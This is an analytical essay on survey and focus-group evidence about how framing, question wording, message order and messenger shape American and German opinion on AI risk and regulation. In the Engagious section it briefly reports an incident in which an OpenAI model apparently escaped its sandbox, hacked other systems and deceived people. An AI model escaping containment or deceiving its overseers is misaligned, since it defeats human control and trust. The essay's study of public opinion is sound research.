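An earlier American experiment found much smaller shifts in opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used the same March 2020 survey as the Delaware report, with 1,936 adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

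The researchers combined three questions, on developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, into a scale of support from 0 to 4. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, and the control group averaged 2.50. Neither sentence made a statistically significant difference from the control group, but the 0.18-point gap between the two was significant, with a standardised effect of 0.17. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, and the order made no difference.

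If we again guess that the standard deviation in the Georgia State data is 1.6 points, the benefit article raised support for development by about 0.15 standard deviations and the risk article lowered it by about 0.42. The 2020 sentences moved support by about 0.10 standard deviations in each direction, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Good news therefore had roughly the same effect in both experiments, but the risk article's effect was well outside the 2020 margin of error.

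Length is the obvious explanation, and it's one that Bingaman and colleagues give for their own small effects. Their respondents saw one sentence once, while a 405-word article has room for several separate arguments, any one of which might strike a particular reader. But both Georgia State articles were long, so length alone should have made the benefit article much stronger than the hopeful sentence as well, and it doesn't seem to have been. (If the removal of fast readers pulled both article groups down, the benefit article was stronger than it looks, and length becomes a better explanation.)

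The type of harm may matter more. Bingaman and colleagues cite nanotechnology research which suggests that frames work better when they name specific risks or benefits to individuals. An article about everyday harms can do that, but "the end of humanity" is a very broad risk. Many people also already knew of that idea. In the Delaware report, more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race. About half of the sample had first been shown the frightening sentence, alone or with the hopeful one, which may have raised that figure.

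The effect of combining several arguments is hard to separate from the effect of length, but the 2020 experiment, which also varied the pictures people saw, offers one hint that the effects of messages add up. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with images of the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with images of killer machines from films. That gap of 0.48 points is more than twice the gap between the sentences alone, but chance has probably exaggerated it because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 small groups.

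Timing may also matter. According to UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, 27 percent of Americans in the 2020 survey had heard a lot about AI, and 13 percent had heard nothing. Framing usually works best on loosely held opinions, which would suggest larger effects in 2020 than in 2024, but the effects were larger in 2024. Everyday harms may have become easier to imagine after ChatGPT's release, making an article about them more convincing. Views could have shifted again since 2024. In October 2025, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which also used the Forthright panel, found that 48.6 percent of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society.

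Comparing the two studies can't show which of these explanations are correct, because the studies differ in all of these ways at once. Telling the explanations apart would require a single experiment in which some people read a sentence and others read an article, with each text covering either extinction or everyday harms.

### Progress and risk in Germany

Two experiments from August 2025 show how much a framing effect can depend on the rest of the text. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026, *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*) recruited 862 people in Germany for the first and 868 for the second.

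In the first, people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the AI more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated it as more useful and were more willing to use such a system, but these differences were smaller and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

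The 0.43 applies only to one third of the participants, however. The researchers also varied how the article described the chatbot, as precise and objective, as warm and empathetic, or in neither way, and the 0.43 is the effect for the plain description. Their interaction terms give the effect for the other two:

- warm description: 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03
- precise description: 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05

Framing made almost no difference to trust for two thirds of the participants. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that either description reassures people who have just read about risks but adds little when the article is already positive.

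In the second experiment, people read a progress or risk article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no detectable direct effect on how they rated the bot, but it had a small indirect effect through fear. The progress article made people less afraid than the risk article did, and this was associated with a rise in trust of about 0.05 points.

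Neither experiment had a group without a frame. The 0.43 could therefore be a gain from the progress article, a loss from the risk article or some of each, so these results can't confirm or refute the asymmetry from Georgia State. They also concern trust in a chatbot as a source of science information, which is quite different from support for developing or regulating AI.

Silva Luna and colleagues had trouble with inattentive respondents too. They had preregistered a rule to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but found it would have removed about three quarters of each sample. Before analysing the data, they raised the limit to five blocks. In the second experiment they still excluded 180 of 1,048 people, either under this rule or for never sending the chatbot a message. These people had already been assigned a progress or risk article,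 so excluding them could bias the comparison, although the same rule applied to every group.

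## The wording of poll questions: YouGov's tests on extinction and a pause

A poll question can itself frame AI, through the facts it mentions and the answers it allows. In spring 2023, several American polls asked about AI in different ways within a few weeks of each other. Adding or removing arguments for a pause in AI development changed support for a pause by only a few points. Changing the type of answer made far more difference, and the share of Americans who seemed to take extinction by AI seriously ranged from 4 to 46 percent depending on the question.

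### A pause with and without its supporters

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on a six-month pause in late March 2023. On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI. The first was whether AI would become more intelligent than people. YouGov opened the second with the words "More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter" and mentioned the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether people would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported a pause, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent weren't sure.

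Last, YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46 percent.

Critics on social media and in the press objected that the pause question cited people who wanted a pause and nobody who opposed one. In response, YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, showing each person one of three wordings at random. One gave no background, and another repeated the original. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

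The think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own version on 14 April. It told 2,444 adults only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The table shows the results of all three polls.

| Date | Background in the question | People | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
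| 3 April | Supporters' case | 20,810 | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | None | about 333 | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April | Supporters' case | about 333 | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | Both sides | about 333 | 60% | 20% |
| 14 April | Both sides, more neutral | 2,444 | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", but its follow-up poll was too small to establish that. The largest gap, between the bare question and the original, is 4 points. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on that gap is

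1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11. The bare question alone is a better answer to the critics. With no mention of leaders or their fears, 57 percent still supported a pause, give or take about 5 points.

Support under the original wording fell from 69 percent on 3 April to 61 percent about a week later. This 8-point drop is twice the largest gap between the three wordings and would rarely occur by chance. YouGov points out that the earlier poll came shortly after the letter's release. The follow-up also left out non-citizens, and it asked about the pause after a series of questions on the end of humanity, which should have raised support, if anything.

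Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording explains their lower figure of 51 percent. They also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov didn't, and 20 percent chose it. Among people who took a side, support was 51 / (51 + 25), or 67 percent, compared with 75 percent for YouGov's two-sided wording. The neutral answer can explain the remaining gap only if most of the people who chose it were lukewarm supporters.

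Differences in the pollsters' samples and methods could also explain the gap. Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70 percent said yes. Monmouth University had asked Americans almost the same question in January, and 55 percent said yes. Since these two pollsters differed by 15 points with nearly the same wording, a 9-point gap between two others is poor evidence of a wording effect.

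### Extinction among other dangers

YouGov changed much more about the extinction question. In the follow-up poll, it dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. The poll first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. People could also answer that it was "impossible" for AI to end humanity, and the 10 percent who chose this skipped the question about concern.

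Again, 46 percent were concerned, 18 percent very and 28 percent somewhat. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), pandemics (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent), and ahead of an act of God (42 percent) and an asteroid (37 percent). When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the original question that November, 43 percent were concerned.

So the 46 percent figure doesn't seem to depend on having just read about technology leaders' fears. But this was not a randomised test of question order, and the changes could have cancelled each other out. Removing the frightening question about a pause may have lowered concern, while opening with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

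A larger effect in the follow-up poll attracted less attention. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 percent were concerned, although this is only one of the ways it could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. But YouGov asked about concern rather than likelihood, and a named danger may be easier to picture. People may also have been thinking of how terrible a nuclear war would be even if it left survivors.

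Concern about extinction and support for a pause don't always go together. In YouGov's follow-up, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. But in Elsey and Moss's poll, the oldest group appeared to be the most supportive of a pause. Many of them presumably supported it for other reasons.

### Rating a danger or picking the worst

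YouGov's pause test varied the argument that respondents read, but everyone answered on the same scale of support. Elsey and Moss also varied the type of answer. They thought "how concerned are you" was ambiguous, because people could take it as asking how probable extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt. They therefore asked separately about probability and about worry in daily life. They also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list.

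The first two figures below come from YouGov's follow-up poll and the rest from Elsey and Moss.

| What people said about AI ending humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about it | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely, with no time limit | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| The single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |

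These answers don't contradict each other. Someone can be somewhat concerned about AI, think it might end humanity in 300 years and still expect nuclear war to do so first. That person would count towards the top two figures and none of the others. If every American rated AI as a serious danger but thought nuclear war was more likely, AI would get zero percent in a single-choice question.

Pandemics show the same pattern. In YouGov's American follow-up, 53 percent were concerned that a pandemic could end humanity, but only 8 percent of Elsey and Moss's respondents picked it as the most likely cause. In a British YouGov poll from 2022, the figure was 30 percent. That poll's figures for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics add to 115 percent, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one cause. The countries and dates differ, but the gap between 53 and 8 percent is much larger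 than the gaps between pollsters on regulation.

The single-choice format is better for judging which danger people put first, while a rating is better for judging whether they take AI seriously at all. Neither format measures how much people think about AI's dangers. Elsey and Moss found that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, about 7 percent included AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024).

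Answer options may also partly explain why two polls disagreed about AI's benefits. Monmouth found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48 percent. Monmouth's question had fewer gradations, so people who expected slightly more good than harm may have settled for "equal". Forty-six percent chose "equal", compared with 19 percent who chose the neutral answer in Elsey and Moss's version. But Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could have made people imagine something more hostile than a chatbot. Nobody varied the description and the answer options separately, so the polls can't show which mattered more.

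### Agreeing with the extinction statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults. Fifty-nine percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it.

Fifty-nine percent agreed with the statement, although only 4 percent had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction seven weeks earlier. These results are compatible because a person can agree that AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above either of them. Agreeing also required nothing further of respondents, and Rethink Priorities warns that it may not carry over to support for specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

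The comparison with nuclear war put some people off. Rethink Priorities later asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why. Researchers coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36 percent of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. One person thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote "It's not nuclear war bad". Many named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent).

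Another 23 percent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. One of them remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Only about 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction, although campaigners on the subject often worry about sounding like science fiction.

The comments give a rough upper limit on how much open disagreement the comparison could have caused. About 123 of the 1,101 respondents, or 11 percent, mentioned other priorities. Even if all of them would have accepted a statement that left out pandemics and nuclear war, disagreement in this sample would have fallen only from 31 to 20 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, since people often find reasons for an answer after giving it. The comparison may also have led others to agree by making the risk sound serious. Rethink Priorities recommended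 an experiment with and without the words "pandemics and nuclear war", which could measure the net effect.

### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it can inflate any result based on agreement. In its June poll, Rethink Priorities randomised whether the "agree" or "support" format came first and which end of the scale people saw first. This guards against order effects but not acquiescence, because nobody saw the opposite statement. Surveys still use agreement items. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 96 percent of 89 people at a Harvard event agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, although an audience like that would probably have agreed anyway.

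Advocacy groups use agreement items too. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter regulation, included several in a poll of 1,053 people. Half agreed it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent weren't sure. Seventy-three percent agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves, and 53 percent agreed that they felt afraid of AI. Agreeing with any of these three statements means being wary of AI, so acquiescence would make the public look warier than it is.

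One statement, worded in the opposite direction, said that the respondent didn't care whether AI had generated what they read or watched, and 66 percent disagreed. Most people evidently weren't agreeing with every statement, but a minority could have been.

AIPI could have estimated the size of that minority by showing half of its sample the reverse statement, that slowing AI would be a bad thing. If 43 percent had agreed with it, compared with the 33 percent who disagreed with the original, about 10 percent of people would seem to agree with either version. Genuine support for slowing AI would then be closer to 40 percent than 50.

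A choice between two options avoids acquiescence, since there is no statement to agree with, but it can lead people with different views to give the same answer. AIPI also asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83 percent said slower. At least 33 percent of the sample must have chosen "slower" without agreeing that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good. Some may have wanted a slightly slower pace. Others may have been happy with the current pace or had no opinion, and the results list no answer for either.

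The question format also changed how divided the parties appeared. Seventy-six percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats agreed with stopping or significantly slowing AI, a gap of 33 points. When respondents could choose only "faster" or "slower," the gap shrank to 8 points (90 and 82 percent).

In another AIPI question, the wording of the answer options implied that future threats are worse than present ones, which the two sides dispute. Respondents had to choose whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or on "more dangerous but unknown threats". Fifty-three percent chose the more dangerous threats and 19 percent the weaker ones. Without such labels, Hoes and Gilardi's respondents had rated the impact of present and future threats about equally.

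### Percentages and odds

In its June poll, Rethink Priorities also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15 percent, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of Americans would answer exactly zero. A newspaper could write quite different headlines from the same answers, depending on whether it reported the average, the median or the most common answer.

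The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how people expressed the probability. In 2022 it had run a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a companion survey of the public in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

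The institute asked several hundred people recruited through Prolific to estimate the chance of various disasters by 2100. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent. The researchers then asked the same people again, but first showed them examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and had them answer as odds ("1 in X"). The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

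The new estimate was 600,000 times smaller than 2% (1 in 50), even though nobody had given these people a reason to think AI was safer.

The researchers added the examples and switched to odds at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The switch alone could matter, because few people would think of typing 0.0000033 percent, the equivalent of 1 in 30 million. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't go lower than 1 in 100 without saying zero. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than the equivalent "5 percent", so they might choose a smaller probability when expressing the same feeling of low risk as odds. That seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably account for much of the difference.

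The new figure isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one. The institute explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore very small probabilities but overestimate them when asked to think about them. That would make 2 percent too high. But a list of very rare events also suggests to respondents that the right answer is very small. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low.

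People who think about technology professionally can also describe their views on AI in words that don't match their numerical estimates. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing extinction at around 15 percent. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the list of rare events on its experts or superforecasters.

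## The order of messages: present harms first, extinction later

Engagious, a message-testing company, recommends that campaigners talk about AI's present harms first and only then raise the possibility of catastrophe. It based this advice on focus groups in summer 2026, but it never tried another order. The best experiments on message order concern other political subjects. They found that the effect of order depends on how carefully people think and how much time passes between messages.

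### The sequence Engagious recommends

Engagious held its focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The sessions were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial, or use an on-screen equivalent, to show their reaction to each moment of a script. According to Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges*, the purpose is to find out why a message moved people and then fine-tune its words.

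The company published its advice in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The recommended narrative has four stages:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. **An emerging problem:** an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts a large online library of AI models.
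3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Specific regulations:** safety tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

Only the last of the future problems is an extinction narrative as defined earlier. The other two involve people misusing AI, which listeners may find easier to believe.

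Participants in the first round supported the six regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants people to favour these rules may therefore not need the third stage. That stage could still make people care more about the rules, but Engagious doesn't report measuring this.

Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly.

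### What changed between the rounds

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. While the company was rewriting the script, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. The second script explained the incident instead of citing the three executives.

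Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future problems no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering. This is useful evidence that a concrete case can make a catastrophe easier to imagine. It is much weaker evidence about order, because Engagious assumed from the start that present harms should come first and didn't randomly assign anyone to hear about catastrophe first, or to hear about it without the present harms.

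Even the effect of the incident is hard to isolate. The second script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored better. Conservatives may have reacted better to the second script because it no longer relied on company heads. News coverage also changed between the rounds, although that probably mattered less if most participants had missed the story.

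The company gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how easily a few talkative people could have produced it. Focus group members also hear each other's reactions, so if one person is horrified, others may be more willing to say they are too.

Hoes and Gilardi did not report a comparison that could test part of the reasoning for putting present harms first. If reading about present harms makes extinction more believable, people who read only present-harm headlines should have rated the risk of extinction higher than the control group did. Even that result wouldn't show whether the reverse order works less well.

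### The optimistic script

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script that opposed the case for safety rules, and it did badly. Participants didn't believe its claims of exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its energy use, and they rejected the description of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

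Benefit narratives can still work. The Georgia State article on benefits raised support for AI, and Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated AI's benefits as more likely than existential harm. People may accept that AI will help doctors and still reject a promise of much longer lives. Engagious had also improved its safety script between rounds, but it doesn't describe a similar effort to strengthen the opposing script.

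The order of the two scripts could also matter. If participants heard about escaped models and harm to children first, they were already alarmed when they heard the optimistic script, and so harder to win over. Engagious doesn't say which script came first. Alternating the order between groups would have been a simple precaution, although with so few groups it could have revealed only a very large effect.

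### The advantage of the first or last word

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how the order of opposing arguments affects people's views. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published a book on the subject in 1957. In a primacy effect, the first message has more influence on people's final views, and in a recency effect, the last one does. Smith's encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many early studies found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

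Norman Miller and Donald Campbell thought timing could explain the disagreement. In 1959 they split the record of a damages trial into two blocks, one with all of the plaintiff's case and the other with all of the defence's. The second block had more influence when people heard it a week after the first and judged straight away. The first block had more influence when people heard the two back to back and judged a week later.

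Forgetting alone can produce the first of these results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a benefit message raises support for AI by 0.4 points, an extinction message lowers it by 0.4, and each effect halves every week. If people hear both on the same day, the effects cancel out. If they hear the benefit message a week before the extinction message and answer straight after the second, the combined effect is

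0.4 × ½ − 0.4 = −0.2.

In the opposite order it is +0.2, so the two groups end up 0.4 points apart after hearing the same arguments. But this model can't produce a primacy effect, because the older message always fades more. A primacy effect requires the first message to change how people receive the second, for example by giving them an opinion to defend.

Which of two opposing messages has more influence seems to depend on how much thought people give the subject. In two experiments, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, varied the order of the messages and the personal relevance of the topic. The first message had more influence in situations that encouraged careful thought, and the second had more in situations that didn't.

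Political scientists have reached similar conclusions. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman showed people different combinations of frames about a plan to limit urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

*Artists or art thieves* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI image generators, fits this pattern. In December 2022, the researchers showed Americans one of four real tweets or none. A tweet defending AI images as real art raised support for AI art by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and one about artists' concerns lowered it by 0.28. A tweet presenting both sides changed support by −0.08, which was not statistically significant and is close to the sum of the other two effects, −0.05.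 The match may be partly luck, since the two-sided tweet was a separate news item about an AI picture that had won a state fair prize.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman extended their experiments to messages received at different times. The topics were urban growth and the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. When people received competing messages together, the messages again neutralised each other. When days or weeks passed between messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who deliberately evaluated the information as they received it had more stable views and gave more weight to the earlier message.

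In later work on counter-framing, Chong and Druckman found that a reply always worked on people whose first opinion was weak, no matter how long it was delayed. They warned that tactics that work on these people may be counterproductive with those who hold stronger views.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what participants read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information in an experiment on health care policy, and the results changed dramatically. The first frame tended to prevail because people looked for material that agreed with it. Someone whose first serious encounter with AI is a warning of extinction might likewise read more warnings and never see a later message about AI's benefits.

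For AI, this research suggests that the last message will usually have more influence on people who pay the subject little attention, and the first message on those who think hard about it. But it has little bearing on Engagious's sequence, because primacy and recency effects concern opposing messages, and present harms and extinction are both reasons to worry about AI. Engagious's theory is that hearing about familiar problems makes listeners more willing to believe in unfamiliar ones. An experiment that found strong recency effects between messages about benefits and extinction would not test that theory.

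### The Harvard event

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 began with the case for extinction risk and then turned to objections. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

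*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys they could match, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

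That 20-point rise in the median overstates how much people moved. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when ranked from lowest to highest, so it could change only by jumping from one midpoint to another. It moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

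People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the newcomers' larger rise. The larger rise fits the general finding that messages have more effect on loosely held opinions. The fall among the experts comes from only two people.

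Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if estimates tended to rise than if they were equally likely to rise or fall. This makes chance a poor explanation for the rise, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused it, because there was no control group. Answering the same question twice, or feeling pressure to agree with the speaker, could also have raised the estimates. The anonymous survey should have reduced that pressure, as the paper notes, but couldn't remove it.

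The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. Another 40 people answered only the first survey; perhaps some were unimpressed and left early. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares, an author of both the paper and the book, also had an interest in the result. The study had no delayed follow-up.

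A third survey straight after the talk would have revealed more about the effect of order. Estimates might have risen by 15 points during the talk and then fallen as Kestin raised objections, or they might have risen only after people heard Soares answer them. Both patterns could produce the same final result, but the first would suggest that campaigners should avoid debates, and the second that they should welcome them.

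### An experiment that would test the order

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read a developed case for AI's benefits either before or after a developed warning of extinction. The closest is a 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which one group read both a hopeful sentence and a sentence about the end of humanity. The order made no detectable difference, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The group was probably about a quarter of the 1,936 respondents. If half of it read each order, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.19 points, slightly more than the 0.18-point gap between people who read only the hopeful sentence and people who read only the frightening one.

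Two other studies each have part of the design needed to test message order. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* randomised the order of questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Government regulation had a larger effect on people's answers when a topic came second (by 0.04) or third (by 0.03) than when it came first. Answering questions on one AI topic can slightly change the answers on the next, but fatigue or practice could be the reason. None of the topics was a benefit or extinction narrative.

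In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers placed a summary stressing either benefits or harms at the top or in the middle of a page of search results. There were five groups of about 400 people, including a control group that saw no summary. No one saw more than one summary, so the study can't show how an earlier message changes the response to an opposing one.

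A suitable experiment would combine these features. Each person would read two texts of equal length:

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit first | Benefits | Extinction |
| Extinction first | Extinction | Benefits |
| Benefit only | Benefits | Neutral |
| Extinction only | Extinction | Neutral |
| Control | Neutral | Neutral |

Half of each single-message group would read the neutral text first and half would read it second, so that the message appeared in both positions, as it does across the first two groups. Everyone would then rate the chance of extinction, their support for developing AI and their support for regulation. The difference between the first two groups would be the order effect. The other three groups would show how strong each message is alone. This matters because order might make little difference if one article is much better than the other. Using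 several versions of each text would make the result less likely to depend on one well-written article.

The researchers would repeat the questions two or three weeks later, because an advantage for the last message may fade and an advantage for the first may appear only after a delay, as in the damages trial. A second version of the experiment would separate the two texts by a week, which is closer to how people follow the news. To test Engagious's advice, researchers could replace the benefit text with one on present harms and see whether readers find extinction more plausible when the extinction text comes second.

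The main obstacle is the sample size required. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference of *d* between two groups, a study needs about 15.7 / *d*² people in each. For an order effect of 0.1, that is 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 across all five groups. If the effect halved before the follow-up, about 6,280 people in each of the two order groups would have to return for the study to detect what remained.

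## Who delivers the message: scientists, journalists and company heads

Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei unconvincing, but the groups couldn't show whether the same warnings would have worked better coming from someone else. The best experiment so far on who delivers messages about AI compared scientists with journalists and found almost no difference. But those messages were about energy use, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with company heads.

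### Why the speaker might matter

Psychologists have studied the credibility of sources since at least 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an early experiment. Later researchers usually distinguish a source's competence, or whether it is able to give correct information, from its trustworthiness, or whether it is willing to, according to *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023). People might judge an engineer at an AI company to be competent but untrustworthy.

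Trustworthiness depends partly on motive, because listeners have reason to discount a speaker who gains from being believed. It may also depend on shared identity, since people often assume that someone from their own party or church wants what they want. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment relevant to both, in which short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the other party made it less persuasive, though it still changed some minds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay truthful, so the drop in persuasion probably came from how people saw the source.

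Speakers can be more persuasive when they take a surprising position. Listeners may take a call for a carbon tax more seriously from an oil executive than from an environmentalist, because they can't easily explain the executive's position by self-interest.

The messenger may also make no difference, especially if the message contains other reasons to believe it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gives its main result in its title. The researchers asked for messages of about 100 words, each with two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. Readers could trust those experts whether a person or an AI had written the text.

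### The same text from a scientist or a journalist

In 2025, Brodeur and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. After exclusions, the main analysis included 2,142 people, about 430 per group. The control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with other measures. The other two read that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses.

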